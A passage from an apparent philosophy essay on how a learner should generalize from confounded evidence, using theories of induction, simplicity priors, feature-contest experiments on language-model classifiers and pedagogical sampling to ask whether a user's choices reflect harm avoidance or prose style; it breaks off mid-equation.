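Norton's examples come from the history of science, but the computer scientist Russell had already tried to use the same idea in programs. In *Preliminary Steps Toward the Automation of Induction* (1986), he asked why a traveller who meets her first Italian, Giuseppe, concludes that all Italians speak Italian but not that all Italians are called Giuseppe. Each conclusion has one supporting instance and no counterexample. She draws only the first because she knows that people of one nationality usually share a language but have a variety of names.

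Russell called the useful kind of regularity a determination. "Nationality determines language" means that for any people x and y, any nationality w and any language z,

Nationality(x, w) and Nationality(y, w) and Language(y, z) → Language(x, z)

This has the same structure as Haüy's principle, with nationality in place of chemical substance and language in place of crystal form. Combined with one example of an Italian who speaks Italian, it deductively implies that all Italians speak Italian. The traveller does not have to know in advance which language Italians speak, because the example shows it. Russell also required a determination to have support from outside the case in question, such as French people who speak French, because otherwise it would only repeat the induction it is meant to support.

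Jewels need a weaker regularity, since diamonds come in several colours and one stone does not show what colour others of its type will be. But where many stones of one type have all had the same colour, the rest have usually had it too, as with sapphires, rubies and amethysts. This regularity supports the inference that emeralds are green. The regularity would have many exceptions if "colour" included versions of "grue" whose date had passed. Russell did not think such predicates were defective in themselves. He imagined a weevil that lives only on treasury bonds that have not yet matured, and that would find dated predicates natural.

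This test still does not rule out a version of "grue" with a later date. Russell acknowledged that the supporting regularities must run out somewhere, leaving a plain induction that no further regularity supports. He wanted to push that point as far back as possible.

### What supports the background facts

Critics of Norton raise the same difficulty, since people presumably learned the facts that license an induction through earlier inductions, which needed licensing facts of their own. Skeels, in *A Tale of Two Nortons*, describes a quick way to stop the regress by holding that facts, unlike beliefs and rules, are not the kind of thing that needs justification. For example, radium chloride either has one crystal form or it doesn't. Norton likewise separates whether an inference is good, which depends on the facts, from how anyone could know that it is. The separation is sound, but it doesn't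 answer the doubter's question of which inferences to trust.

Norton gives a fuller reply in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, where he follows the regress and finds that it consists of ordinary science. For example, perpetual motion is impossible because energy is conserved. Hermann von Helmholtz defended that law in a lecture in the winter of 1862–63 by going through falling weights, steam engines, chemical reactions and batteries one at a time. Each of these cases rested on further measurements, such as James Joule's of how much heat a given amount of work produces. The chain of support runs through other scientific findings rather than up to ever more general principles. It sometimes returns to its start, as when the conservation of mass and the conservation of energy came to support each other after Einstein. Norton thinks that a critic who objects to such a circle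 must show that it does some harm. This seems right about mature sciences, but it is less reassuring in areas without a mature science to draw on, such as the study of why people prefer one AI assistant to another.

Another objection concerns learners who know nothing relevant. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* reports Thomas Kelly's suggestion that critics of Norton should look to cases where people seem to make rational inductions without knowing any local facts. An infant who expects the second spoonful to taste like the first might be an example. Norton can reply that the infant's inference is good if the local facts support it, whether or not the infant knows them, and Quine's inborn standards would explain why infants make such inferences. But a critic who calls the infant rational means more than that the facts happen to support its inference.

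*The Facts of the Matter* (2022) raises a different worry, that the main disputes between theories of induction depend on normative judgments about its proper standards and aims, not on material facts. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, a chapter of Norton's earlier book, gives part of an answer. He argues that two people can hold opposed values without either being wrong, but that the world determines which methods lead to truth, so reading entrails does not become reliable because a community prizes it. This answer works where truth is the agreed aim, but it does not help when a user and a developer want a tool to learn different things from the same choices.

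### Why care which properties are privileged?

Suppose Lewis is right that green is more natural than grue. Realists infer that people ought to reason in terms of green. In a 2018 paper, Shamik Dasgupta asked why that follows from the metaphysical fact. "Natural" and "privileged" sound like praise, but without those words the claim is only that green has a certain status that grue lacks. The grue speaker can pick out another status that grue has and green lacks, and prefer properties with that status.

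Theodore Sider held that belief aims at the world's real divisions just as it aims at truth, so someone who ignores them fails at inquiry. This seems to raise the question of why the grue speaker should care about inquiry, since they may be content with an activity that is almost inquiry. A more practical reply is that natural properties appear in the laws of nature, so predictions that use them come true, and everybody wants true predictions. But predictions using "green" and "grue" succeed equally well before *t*, and expecting laws in natural terms to keep holding is itself an induction. Dasgupta found none of the realist's answers satisfactory and took this to favour a view like Goodman's, on which people bring the categories to the world.

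His objection is weaker against Boyd and Norton, who do not rely on a special status. The fact that cyanide disables an enzyme is a reason to expect a death, so anyone who wants the patient to live has a reason to care about it. The doctor can still doubt that the enzyme will behave next month as it does now, but this doubt is the regress again rather than a question about value.

Neth also finds a difference between green and grue that doesn't depend on privilege. Suppose someone will examine ten emeralds in random order, and a stone's colour gives no information about its place in the order. Call a stone "grue" if it is among the first five and green, or among the last five and blue. Five green and five blue stones can come in 252 orders, all equally probable, and "all grue" requires exactly one of them, so its prior can't exceed 1/252. With twenty stones, where the first five must be green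 and the rest blue, the limit is 1/15,504. "All green" has no such limit, because ten green stones have only one order.

With two stones the limit is only 1/2, so the learner who spread belief over the possible numbers of grue stones, and expected the next stone to be blue, stays within it. Neth also treats random order and independence as conditions on what the learner believes. A realist who wants to explain why those beliefs are right about emeralds will again appeal to facts about chromium and mining.

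### Whether harm has a pattern

Stones and salts are favourable examples for realists. In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), John McDowell gave a reason to think that values are a harder case. He was arguing against philosophers who divide a concept such as cruelty into a neutral description and an attitude of disapproval. If they were right, an outsider who did not share the attitude could use the description to work out which new acts insiders would call cruel. McDowell doubted that this is always possible. Two acts alike in every neutral respect could not differ in cruelty, but cruel acts may still share nothing that someone could recognise without appreciating the concern that gives the concept its point.

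The same could be true of avoiding harm. To avoid harm, an assistant may refuse to tell one person the lethal dose of a drug but tell a nurse at once. It may warn one customer about a loan and keep quiet about another customer's illness. These responses have little in common as text, and a learner that doesn't know why people mind being hurt might find no rule in them.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to arguments of this kind in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000). People learn moral words from a finite number of examples and then often agree on how to apply them to new cases. If the examples had no pattern in their ordinary features, a learner could only memorise them, and nothing would make the next use of a word right or wrong. Since people do learn these words, the three philosophers concluded, there must be a pattern, even if nobody can state it.

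McDowell's defenders can answer that cruel acts do share something, their cruelty, which people with ordinary human sensibilities notice. But a sensibility has to respond to something, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith will say that this is the pattern. Both sides may be largely right. Funny remarks probably have no common feature that would interest a creature without a sense of humour, yet such a creature could learn to predict laughter by studying the audience. The remarks do follow a pattern, but only the audience's reactions make them a single kind.

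Colour is similar. Surfaces that reflect quite different mixtures of light can look the same green, and they belong together because of the receptors in the human eye. So "green" too may lack a simple pattern from outside the human point of view, yet it is a standard example of a projectible predicate. If McDowell is right about harm, "avoids harm" could still be projectible, though a learner without the human reaction, or some model of it, would have trouble projecting it.

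### Comparing harm with formality

None of this makes "avoids harm" a more natural grouping than "writes formally". Neither is close to being one of Lewis's perfectly natural properties, and formality may be the closer of the two, because a short program can estimate how formal a text is by counting contractions, slang words and long sentences, while nobody has a comparable count for harm. By Boyd's standard they look about equal. Schools, editors and employers encourage the features of formal prose as a group, so a letter without contractions probably has no slang either. Harms also cluster, since injury tends to bring pain, lost work and dependence on others. Boyd argued in 1988 that human goods such as friendship and control over one's own life support one another and form a kind in his sense. That would make induction as legitimate in morality as in biology, but it wouldn't put morality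 ahead of prose style. Quine's inborn standards of similarity don't obviously favour either grouping.

If harm avoidance is not the more natural grouping, a realist cannot call the style prediction a mistake for using a worse category. By Lewis's measure, the harm-avoidance prediction might even be the mistaken one.

Perhaps the comparison should be between traits of the user rather than groupings of assistants, since the learner is trying to find out about the user. Someone's concern about harm may affect how they vote, drive and treat strangers, while a taste for formal prose affects much less. Caring about harm could therefore be an important property of a person even if the acts that avoid harm have no neat pattern. This is a reason to expect the concern, where it exists, to influence many choices, but a weaker reason to think it produced these forty, because the solicitor may care a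 great deal about harm and still have chosen every time for the prose.

On Norton's theory, the correct generalization depends on facts about users, but not every such fact would help. Suppose that each user chooses by a single feature and never changes it. This resembles Haüy's principle and might even be true, but the learner still couldn't tell which feature the user goes by, because the forty choices display both. Haüy's principle was useful because it named crystal form as the feature that carries over, and so excluded being in Paris. The learner needs something equally specific, such as "people choosing between assistants generally go by what the assistants do and put up with the prose". If that is true of users like this one, it licenses the value prediction, whether or not the learner knows it. If solicitors generally do the reverse, that licenses the style prediction for a solicitor.

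Neth's argument from random order doesn't fill the gap. If swapped pairs had been as likely as the pairs the user saw, the chance of seeing no swapped pairs in forty would be less than one in a trillion. Something about how the user came to see these pairs kept the two features together, so the learner can't treat the choices as a random sample of all possible pairs.

A researcher could look for the missing fact by offering swapped pairs to a few hundred similar users. If nearly all of them chose the harm-avoiding assistant, the realist would have a reason to call the value rule the correct generalization from this user's record. That reason would come from psychology, not from the moral importance of harm. If the users split evenly, there would be no such fact about the group, and neither prediction would be a mistake.

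## The view that the simplest generalization is correct

Many scientists would choose between the value rule and the style rule by Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. This is attractive because anyone can apply it to the forty choices alone, without surveying other users or knowing any facts about solicitors. But to serve as a standard of correctness, it needs a measure of simplicity and a reason to think that the simpler rule is the right one to infer.

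### Simplicity in bits

Computer scientists measure how simple something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A universal machine is, roughly, a general-purpose programming language: it can run a program for anything that any computer can compute. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x on a universal machine U is

K_U(x) = the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes U output x

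*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives an example in Python. A program that prints zeros forever takes two short lines, while one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever needs a counter and several more lines. A sequence of ten zeros fits both programs, but the first is simpler.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of this theory, turned the measure into a prior. Imagine writing a program by tossing a coin for each bit. The chance of producing a particular program of 20 bits is 1 in 2²⁰, and each extra bit halves it. The prior of x is the chance that the coin produces some program that outputs x:

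m_U(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that make U output x

where |p| is the length of p in bits. An object gains a little from having many programs, but the shortest one largely settles the matter. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) sets out, m_U(x) equals 2^(−K_U(x)) to within a constant factor that depends only on the machine.

To apply this to the user, we can treat a rule as a table of the predicted choice for every pair of assistants. Suppose that the shortest program for the value rule is ten bits longer than the shortest program for the style rule. A single typed letter usually takes eight bits, so this is a small difference. Counting only the shortest programs, the prior odds of value to style are 1 to 2¹⁰, or 1 to 1,024, so a learner who considers only these two rules gives the value rule a probability of less than 0.001. The forty choices don't change this probability.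 If the user then chooses the harm-avoiding, informal assistant from a swapped pair, and the likelihood ratio is again 9 to 1, the odds rise to 9 to 1,024. After three such choices the odds are 729 to 1,024, so the learner still favours style. After four they are 6,561 to 1,024, and the value rule has a probability of about 0.86.

The prior gives a definite answer, though separating cases can quickly overturn it. Its defenders also have a theorem in its favour, which measures a learner's errors by log loss, or −log₂ of the probability the learner gave to what actually happened. If the prior gives a hypothesis a weight of 2^(−10), then on any sequence of events the learner's total loss is at most ten bits more than that of someone who believed the hypothesis from the start. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that this has little to do with simplicity, since the proof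 needs only that the hypothesis has some positive weight. A prior that gave long programs more weight than short ones, while leaving out none, would have the same kind of guarantee. The theorem is therefore a reason to give both rules some weight, but not to give the shorter one more.

### Which language to count in

The subscript U matters, because a rule that is short in one language may be long in another. The standard reply is the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

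|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The proof is that U can run any V program with an interpreter for V in front of it, and the interpreter adds the same number of bits to every program. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses Lisp and Python as an example and notes that this constant may be large but does not matter for long enough strings.

Forty choices between two options carry at most forty bits, whereas a one-kilobyte interpreter takes 8,000. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* acknowledges that the theorem has little to offer for small samples like this. Even a tiny constant can decide which rule is simpler. Suppose that in one language the style rule takes 300 bits and the value rule 310. A second language has a built-in instruction for recognising harm but handles prose more clumsily, so the style rule takes 310 bits and the value rule 300.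 The languages differ by only ten bits on each rule, but switching from the first to the second changes the odds from 1,024 to 1 in favour of style to 1,024 to 1 in favour of value. Sterkenburg adds that we can make the difference for a given object as large as we like if we choose the machines after seeing it.

Defenders answer that different versions of Solomonoff's prior converge as evidence accumulates, so the choice of language matters less and less. This convergence does not help with confounded evidence. If the record contains only one kind of pair, the users of the two languages will increasingly agree that the next choice will resemble the earlier ones. But they can still each give odds of 1,024 to 1 for opposite predictions about a swapped pair, because the record contains no evidence about that case.

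Neth raises a further problem for the reply. No computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly, and Neth shows that the computable approximations defenders propose for practical use do not always converge. Defenders therefore have to choose between convergence and a usable method. Sterkenburg gives a short argument, adapted from Hilary Putnam, that no better program could avoid this choice. Suppose that some program eventually learned to predict every sequence that a computer can generate. We could then write a second program that runs the first before each step and outputs a bit to which the first assigns a probability of no more than one half. A computer can generate the resulting sequence, but the first program never learns to predict it.

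*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), a defence of Solomonoff's approach, accepts that for any short record someone can choose a machine that predicts any continuation. It proposes making the record long by putting everything already known in front of it. This might well work for the user. A learner that had read a few million accounts of why people choose things would have plenty of evidence about values and tastes, so the choice of machine would matter less. But then the learner's knowledge of other people would favour one rule over the other, much as knowledge of crystals did for Marie Curie.

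### Counting only in measurable terms

Scorzato's proposal of 2025 is meant to remove the dependence on language. He begins with a trick that makes any theory as short as possible. Take a theory whose laws are equations, such as force equals mass times acceleration. Move everything in each equation to the left, so that it reads "something equals zero". Square the left-hand sides, add them up and call the total Ξ. The whole theory now reads

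Ξ = 0

and no rival could be shorter. Claims that are not equations can go in too, since we can define a quantity that is zero when the claim is true and one when it is false. The same trick would reduce either of our rules to "the user takes the Ξ assistant".

Scorzato ties a theory's simplicity to what people can measure. On his account, a theory must list the basic quantities it takes to be directly measurable, and how precisely each can be measured. Two formulations are equivalent only if they are logically equivalent and allow the same measurements with the same precision. The theory's complexity is the length of its shortest equivalent formulation. This usually rules out "Ξ = 0", because nobody has an instrument that measures Ξ.

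A theorist could claim that Ξ is directly measurable. Scorzato rules this out by requiring each direct measurement to give one central value with a convex region of uncertainty around it, meaning one that includes everything between any two of its points. A thermometer can show 20 °C give or take a degree, but it cannot show "either about 20 or about 30". Grue fails this requirement because someone who finds a green stone without knowing when it was first examined has to report two separate possibilities.

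He also applies the idea to people. According to a joke conspiracy theory, the German city of Bielefeld does not exist and everyone who claims to have lived there is lying. A believer could shorten the theory by defining "Ξ-people" as everyone except the supposed residents and assuming that Ξ-people rarely lie. But using this word throughout history and social science would require every survey to have asked whether people had lived in Bielefeld. No such data exist, so the shorter theory is less accurate than the ordinary one.

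The proposal does not obviously separate value from style. Formality passes the convexity test, because a rater can score a letter's formality, give or take a point, by reading it. Whether harm passes depends on what the rater knows. For example, the lethal dose of a drug is safe to tell a nurse but not someone in despair. A rater who sees only the answer can only report one extreme or the other, which by Scorzato's test is the sign of an indirect measurement. The value rule then needs further quantities, such as who was asking, so the style rule is shorter.

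If raters know the context and can score harm as readily as formality, both count as basic quantities and the two rules have about the same length. Scorzato's method discards the more complex theory only when the difference in complexity exceeds the uncertainty in estimating it, so it would keep both. It would favor the value rule only if people could score harm directly but had to work out formality by counting contractions and slang, and the opposite seems more likely.

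Scorzato also does not claim that simpler theories are more likely to be true. He offers his measure as a description of the choices scientists already agree on, and invites critics to find a counterexample. So even if one rule were clearly simpler by his measure, the learner would know only which rule scientists would keep, not which one the user follows.

### The fewest changes of mind

Oliver Schulte and Kevin Kelly defend simplicity without assuming that the world is simple or that one language is special. They ask which way of forming beliefs reaches the truth with the fewest changes of mind. In *Means-Ends Epistemology*, Schulte (2001) considers a physicist who wants to know whether a certain particle exists, on the assumption that if it does, some experiment will eventually detect it. If she denies that the particle exists until an experiment detects it, she changes her mind at most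 once. A colleague who starts out believing in the particle must give up that belief after enough failed experiments, or else stay wrong for ever if there is no particle. A later experiment may then detect it, which forces a second change. Both policies reach the truth, but the simpler one requires fewer changes of mind in the worst case. Similarly, someone who expects green emeralds until a blue one turns up changes their mind at most once, while someone who projects a version of "grue" may have to change it twice.

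This argument defines simplicity using only logic. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory*, a hypothesis has rank 0 if some finite body of evidence would rule out all its rivals. Any other hypothesis has rank 1 if some finite body of evidence would rule out all its rivals except those of rank 0, and so on. Hypotheses with higher ranks are simpler. "The particle exists" has rank 0, because one detection settles it, and "there is no such particle" has rank 1. According to a theorem, a learner who wants the best worst case may suspend judgement but may adopt only the single simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. The ranks stay the same when the hypotheses are translated into another language.

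The result depends on which hypotheses the learner considers. Schulte assumes that either all emeralds are green or all are grue for some changeover date, and that this date could be arbitrarily late. He leaves out patterns that change colour more than once, and counts only emeralds that someone eventually examines. He also assumes that the learner wants to reach the truth quickly, because a learner who cared only about avoiding changes of mind could keep waiting. According to the same entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument favours "grue" for some other lists of hypotheses.

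Schulte discusses a list of hypotheses that closely resembles our case. It contains only green and grue with one fixed date. A learner who waits for that date never has to change their mind, and a learner who guesses earlier risks one change whichever hypothesis they choose, so green has no advantage. The value rule and the style rule are in the same position if the learner will later see a swapped pair. Barring slips, the user's choice from that pair would rule out one of them, so both have rank 0 and neither is simpler.

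The learner can break the tie by asking a different question, but depending on the question, the tie can break either way. Suppose one learner asks whether the user will ever choose an informal assistant, and another asks whether the user will ever choose an assistant that does not avoid harm. For both, the efficient policy is to answer no until it happens. The first learner therefore expects the user to choose the formal, fair assistant from the swapped pair, while the second expects the informal, harm-avoiding one. Both have followed Schulte and Kelly's advice, and neither will change their mind more than once.

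### The tanks in the forest

In other cases one rule is much simpler than the other by almost anyone's measure, and the simpler rule is often the one nobody wanted. People in machine learning often tell a story about a neural network meant to detect enemy tanks hiding in a forest. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without tanks on cloudy days, and the network learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* introduces the story as a fable, and it may not be true, but it is still useful as a thought experiment.

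A program that detects brightness can add up the pixel values and compare the total with a threshold. A program that detects tanks has to recognise a shape from many angles, in different light and half hidden by branches. Arbital suggests that brightness would probably be the first concept the network learned. One could design a language with a single instruction for "contains a tank", but in most languages for processing pictures, the brightness program would be shorter by far more than ten bits. If the simplest generalization is the correct one, then the network generalized correctly, which hardly anyone who hears the story believes.

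A defender of simplicity can accept that brightness was the correct generalization and blame the photographer for the confounded evidence. This reply has some merit, since the photographs did not favour tanks over brightness, and a person from a place without tanks might have drawn the same conclusion as the network. But it gives up the claim that, in any sense that matters to its builders, the network ought to have learned the simplest rule.

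I think the defender's better answer is to ask for a simple account of everything we know, not just of the pixels and labels. We know that armies worry about tanks, and that few people would go to such trouble to sort sunny pictures from dull ones. It is therefore simpler to suppose that someone labelled the pictures by whether they contained a tank than by brightness, since we would have to explain why anyone would label them by brightness.

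However, it works mostly because we know something about who made the labels and why, and only slightly because the concept is short.

### Contests between features

Experimenters have run the same kind of contest with real networks. In one series they trained classifiers on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, using passages in which two features always went together. For example, one class contained only computer code with Spanish text, and the other only English prose. When they tested the classifier on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted the passages by language, whether or not they were code.

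They repeated this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, and gave each feature a strength so that the difference between two strengths predicted which feature would win and by how much. Strengths fitted without a given pair still predicted its winner 92 per cent of the time. The strongest features included language and a spelling that replaces letters with digits, while the weakest included lying, harmful advice and flattery. One classifier, trained on emotional falsehoods and unemotional truths, put a flat passage with the truths even though it claimed that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. Harmful advice was stronger in a model with 27 billion parameters, so its weakness depends partly on the learner's size. The experimenters think there is around an 80 per cent chance that their overall picture is right.

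These results fit the tank story, but program length does not explain all of them. The experimenters trained classifiers either by fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole network, or by probing, which leaves the network unchanged and draws a simple boundary through its internal activity. The two methods ranked the features only roughly alike, with a correlation of 0.63, so the feature a classifier learned could depend on the method even when the passages and the network were the same. It also depended on how the features were paired, although changing the pairing made neither feature simpler. A model fine-tuned to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but it learned confidence when the experimenters paired confidence with sadness and hedging with happiness.

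Separating cases helped, but less reliably than they would for a Bayesian learner choosing between just two rules. The experimenters added one of the missing combinations, labelled by the weaker feature, and tested the classifier on the other. In the first example, this could mean adding English code to the class that already held Spanish code. The classifier then handled the remaining combination as intended in 69 per cent of pairs, and usually failed when one feature was far stronger. These failures are not irrational, because English code refutes the rule "Spanish" but not the rule "Spanish or code", which still fits every label and gives the unwanted answer for Spanish prose. That rule is longer than "code", so a classifier that follows it has not chosen the simplest rule that fits, at least when the rules are written in English.

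In practice, confounding is often partial. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared training sets with spurious correlations of 10 and 90 per cent. Models often, but not always, did worse at the higher level, and no training method was best in every case. Methods that learn from preferences between answers could hold up relatively well in mathematics, while training on example answers did better on complex tasks with a lot of context.

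In the Qwen experiments, fine-tuning usually moved the model towards whichever feature the experimenters told it to classify by, even where the model had favoured the other feature without that instruction. The instruction did not change how well the passages and labels fitted either rule.

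## The view that the person's intention fixes the correct generalization

The instruction told the model what the experimenters meant by their labels, and many people would say a learner should try to find that out. On their view, the correct generalization is the rule that the person who provided the evidence was following or trying to convey, even if many other rules fit. The network in the tank story went wrong, on this view, because the people who labelled the photographs had tanks in mind.

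AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people want, often take for granted that the person's intention fixes the correct generalization. One of their methods, inverse reinforcement learning, uses a record of someone's behaviour to infer their reward function, a numerical score for how much they want each thing they could do. The inferred function is correct if it matches the one the person really has.

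A person can produce evidence as a chooser or as a teacher. A chooser makes decisions for their own purposes, and the record is a by-product. A teacher selects examples so that somebody else will learn a rule. *Learning from others*, by Shafto, Goodman and Frank, also separates learning by observing people from learning by being taught. For a chooser, the correct rule would be the one that explains the choices, and for a teacher it would be the one the teacher had in mind. These rules can differ even when the chooser and teacher are the same person. The solicitor who always picks the formal assistant may also use sample letters to teach a new clerk which advice could hurt a client. The letters are all formal because the solicitor writes that way, but the rule the clerk is meant to learn is about harm.

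### What would the chooser have done?

A natural test for a chooser is to ask, about one of the forty choices, whether the user would have chosen differently if the two assistants had swapped styles and everything else had been the same. The choice depended on style if and only if the answer is yes. The question is about a past choice, so it may have an answer even if nobody ever offers the user a swapped pair. Offering one now would give good but imperfect evidence, since the user may have changed in the meantime.

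The test can mislead when both features matter. Suppose the user gives an assistant three points for avoiding harm and two for formality, and picks the assistant with the higher total. In the original choice, the assistant that avoided harm was also the formal one, so it scored five and the other scored zero. With the styles swapped, it scores three and the other scores two. The user still picks it, so style seems not to matter. But if two assistants avoided harm equally well, the same user would pick the formal one.

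A different problem arises if the user sees one assistant at a time and accepts any that is harm-avoiding or formal. When the user accepts an assistant that is both, the user would still have accepted it if it had been informal, or if it had been fair instead of harm-avoiding. According to the test, neither feature mattered, although the user would have rejected an assistant with neither. Philosophers illustrate this problem with two assassins who fire at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed the victim. The remedy is to ask about every combination of features instead of changing one at a time.

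Even a complete set of answers may not reveal the user's aim. The user might think that people who write formally also check their facts, and so pick the formal assistant to avoid harmful mistakes. The choice then depends on style, but the user cares about harm. If the user learned that formal assistants make just as many mistakes, they would no longer prefer formality. To identify the aim, we would also have to ask what the user would choose if they had different beliefs.

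### How the examples were chosen

In the earlier case, forty confounded choices were no better than one for distinguishing between the possible rules, because the learner took the pairs as given and considered only how probable each choice was. If the person who has the rule in mind also picked the examples, their selection is evidence too.

*A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) uses Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths's distinction between two ways of getting examples. In weak sampling, the examples arise independently of the rule and are then labeled according to it. In strong sampling, they are drawn at random from the things that satisfy the rule.

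Suppose someone draws five assistants at random from all those they find acceptable, and all five are harm-avoiding and formal. Suppose also that the four possible kinds of assistant are equally common. The probability that all five would be formal is (1/2)⁵, or 1/32, if the rule is harm avoidance alone, because half of the acceptable assistants are then informal, and 1 if the rule also requires formality.

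| Rule for accepting an assistant | Share of acceptable assistants that are harm-avoiding and formal | Probability of five in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids harm and is formal | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids harm | 1/2 | 1/32 |
| Is formal | 1/2 | 1/32 |
| Has either feature | 1/3 | 1/243 |

A learner who starts with equal confidence in the four rules ends with about 0.94 confidence in the rule that requires both features, which rejects both assistants in the swapped pair. The value rule and the style rule are still tied, because five formal assistants in a row would be as much of a coincidence under the value rule as five harm-avoiding ones would be under the style rule.

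If someone else composed the pairs, as Ashkinaze and colleagues did for their benchmark, all four rules fit the user's responses equally well, so the run is not evidence for any one rule over the others.

A learner may not know which of these happened. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the person drew the examples at random from the acceptable ones, and a 50% chance that someone else supplied them and would have supplied only formal harm-avoiders whatever the rule. The probability of the run under the value rule is then half of 1 plus half of 1/32, or about 0.52. The evidence for requiring both features falls from 32:1 to about 2:1, and no number of further examples like these could raise it above 2:1.

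People seem to take account of where examples come from. Lewis and Frank (2018) describe a learner who hears several chili peppers called "cabai". If the word meant "pepper", it would be odd that no bell pepper had come up, so the learner has some reason to think it means "chili pepper". *The Intentional Selection Assumption* reports experiments by Fei Xu and Tenenbaum in which learners saw matching examples from either a knowledgeable or a naive source. Learners tended to generalize more narrowly when the source knew the word. Lewis and Frank repeated the experiment five times and found the same effect, but smaller, in the combined results.

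How someone filters the examples also matters. If a zoologist picks out birds and finds that each has a certain enzyme, the lack of mammals in the sample is no evidence about whether mammals have it. If the zoologist picks out animals that have the enzyme and they all turn out to be birds, mammals probably lack it. Hayes, Banner and Navarro, in *Sampling frames, Bayesian inference and inductive reasoning*, found in two studies that people generalize more broadly in the first case than in the second. Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019), in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, tested a Bayesian model of how people reason when selection has removed relevant cases. A learner with the user's record faces the same problem, because someone may have deleted every choice that involved an informal harm-avoider.

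### Learning from a helpful teacher

A good teacher doesn't draw examples at random. To teach someone the word "pepper", a teacher would show a chili and a bell pepper, because two chilies would leave the learner guessing. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths describe this with two equations, where *h* is a rule and *d* the examples:

P_teacher(*d* | *h*) ∝ P_learner(*h* | *d*)^α

P_learner(*h* | *d*) ∝ P_teacher(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*)

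The teacher prefers examples that will make the learner confident of the right rule, and α measures the strength of this preference. The learner applies Bayes's theorem, knowing that the teacher chooses in this way. The teacher's and learner's equations depend on each other, and one way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks at random, work out what a learner would infer, then what a teacher who expects that inference would pick, and repeat until the answers stop changing.

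The four rules for accepting an assistant show how much difference this makes. Suppose the learner gives them equal probability, α is 1, and the learner sees a single acceptable assistant, which is harm-avoiding and formal. If the example was drawn at random from the acceptable assistants, the probability of the rule requiring both features rises from 0.25 to about 0.43. If a helpful teacher chose it, that probability rises to 0.75. A teacher who meant harm avoidance alone would usually have shown an informal harm-avoider, since that example excludes the style rule and the rule requiring both. In the solution to the equations, such a teacher shows a formal harm-avoider only about 13 per cent of the time.

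Shafto and colleagues tested the model with a game about rectangles. A teacher sees a rectangle on a board and marks points inside or outside it, and a learner guesses the rectangle from the points. The model predicts that the teacher will put two inside points in opposite corners and outside points close to the edge. Students who played the teacher did so. After an adjustment for area, 87 per cent of their inside points were in the corners and 97 per cent of their outside points were in the band nearest the rectangle. Students who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the inside points near the corners, but students who had picked the points themselves showed no significant tendency to do this.

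Even infants may distinguish a lesson from an ordinary event. If an adult repeatedly hides a toy under one container and then, in full view, hides it under another, ten-month-olds often keep searching under the first. Shafto and colleagues describe an experiment in which infants made this mistake less often when the adult did not call their name or look back and forth between them and the container. One explanation is that infants who get these signals take the repeated hiding as a lesson about where the toy belongs.

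The model assumes that the teacher has thought of the same rival rules as the learner, but teachers often haven't. The photographer in the tank story never thought about the weather, so he or she had no reason to include a tank on a cloudy day. A network that treated the photographer as a helpful teacher would have wrongly concluded that the sunshine was part of the lesson. Likewise, a developer who assembles forty examples of harm avoidance may never notice that they are all formal. The learner should then infer less from the lack of informal examples, but to do so, it has to know what the developer overlooked.

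A developer may also have no intention about the case that matters. If the developer never considered a choice between a formal, fair assistant and an informal, harm-avoiding one, the intention behind the examples may not cover it. If asked now, the developer would probably say that avoiding harm matters more. That answer may report what the developer meant all along, or it may be a new decision. If it is a new decision, the examples had no single correct generalization until the developer made it.

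### Desires that a person endorses

Nothing said so far about intention favours values over tastes, but an idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt might. In 1971 he described second-order desires, which are desires to have some desires and not others. His best-known example is an addict who wants the drug but also wants not to want it, and hopes to act on the desire to abstain. If the addict takes the drug anyway, it is in a sense against the addict's own will, even though one of the addict's own desires caused it.

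A user could be in a similar position. Suppose the user would choose the formal assistant from a swapped pair but would be embarrassed to discover this, because they want to be someone who puts avoiding harm first. The style rule would predict the user's next choice, but the value rule describes what the user endorses. If the correct generalization is the one that matches the person's own view of what should guide their choices, it is the value rule.

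This may be why a moral value often seems a truer part of a person than a taste. People often wish they were kinder, but few wish they cared more about contractions. Still, a legal translator may have decided after long thought that register matters, may want to go on caring about it, and may regard colleagues who ignore it as careless. If this translator chooses by style, the translator's second-order desires also favor style, and a learner that insisted on the value rule would replace the translator's ideals with its own. Frankfurt explicitly said that second-order desires need not express a moral stance and that someone may form them thoughtlessly.

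Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only another desire, so it is unclear why it should have special authority. The embarrassed user might have picked up the wish to be high-minded from friends, and might on further reflection want to lose it. Appealing to a third-order desire would raise the same question. Watson proposed distinguishing what people value from what they merely want. A person can value good prose as well as morality, so this distinction doesn't put morality first either.

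The forty choices show at most which desires the user acted on. To learn which ones the user endorses, the learner needs other evidence, such as the user's regrets, complaints or stated ideals.

### Telling preferences from mistakes

The embarrassed user and the contented translator make the same choices, even from swapped pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They call what a person does in every situation the person's policy, π, and split it into two parts:

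π = *p*(*R*)

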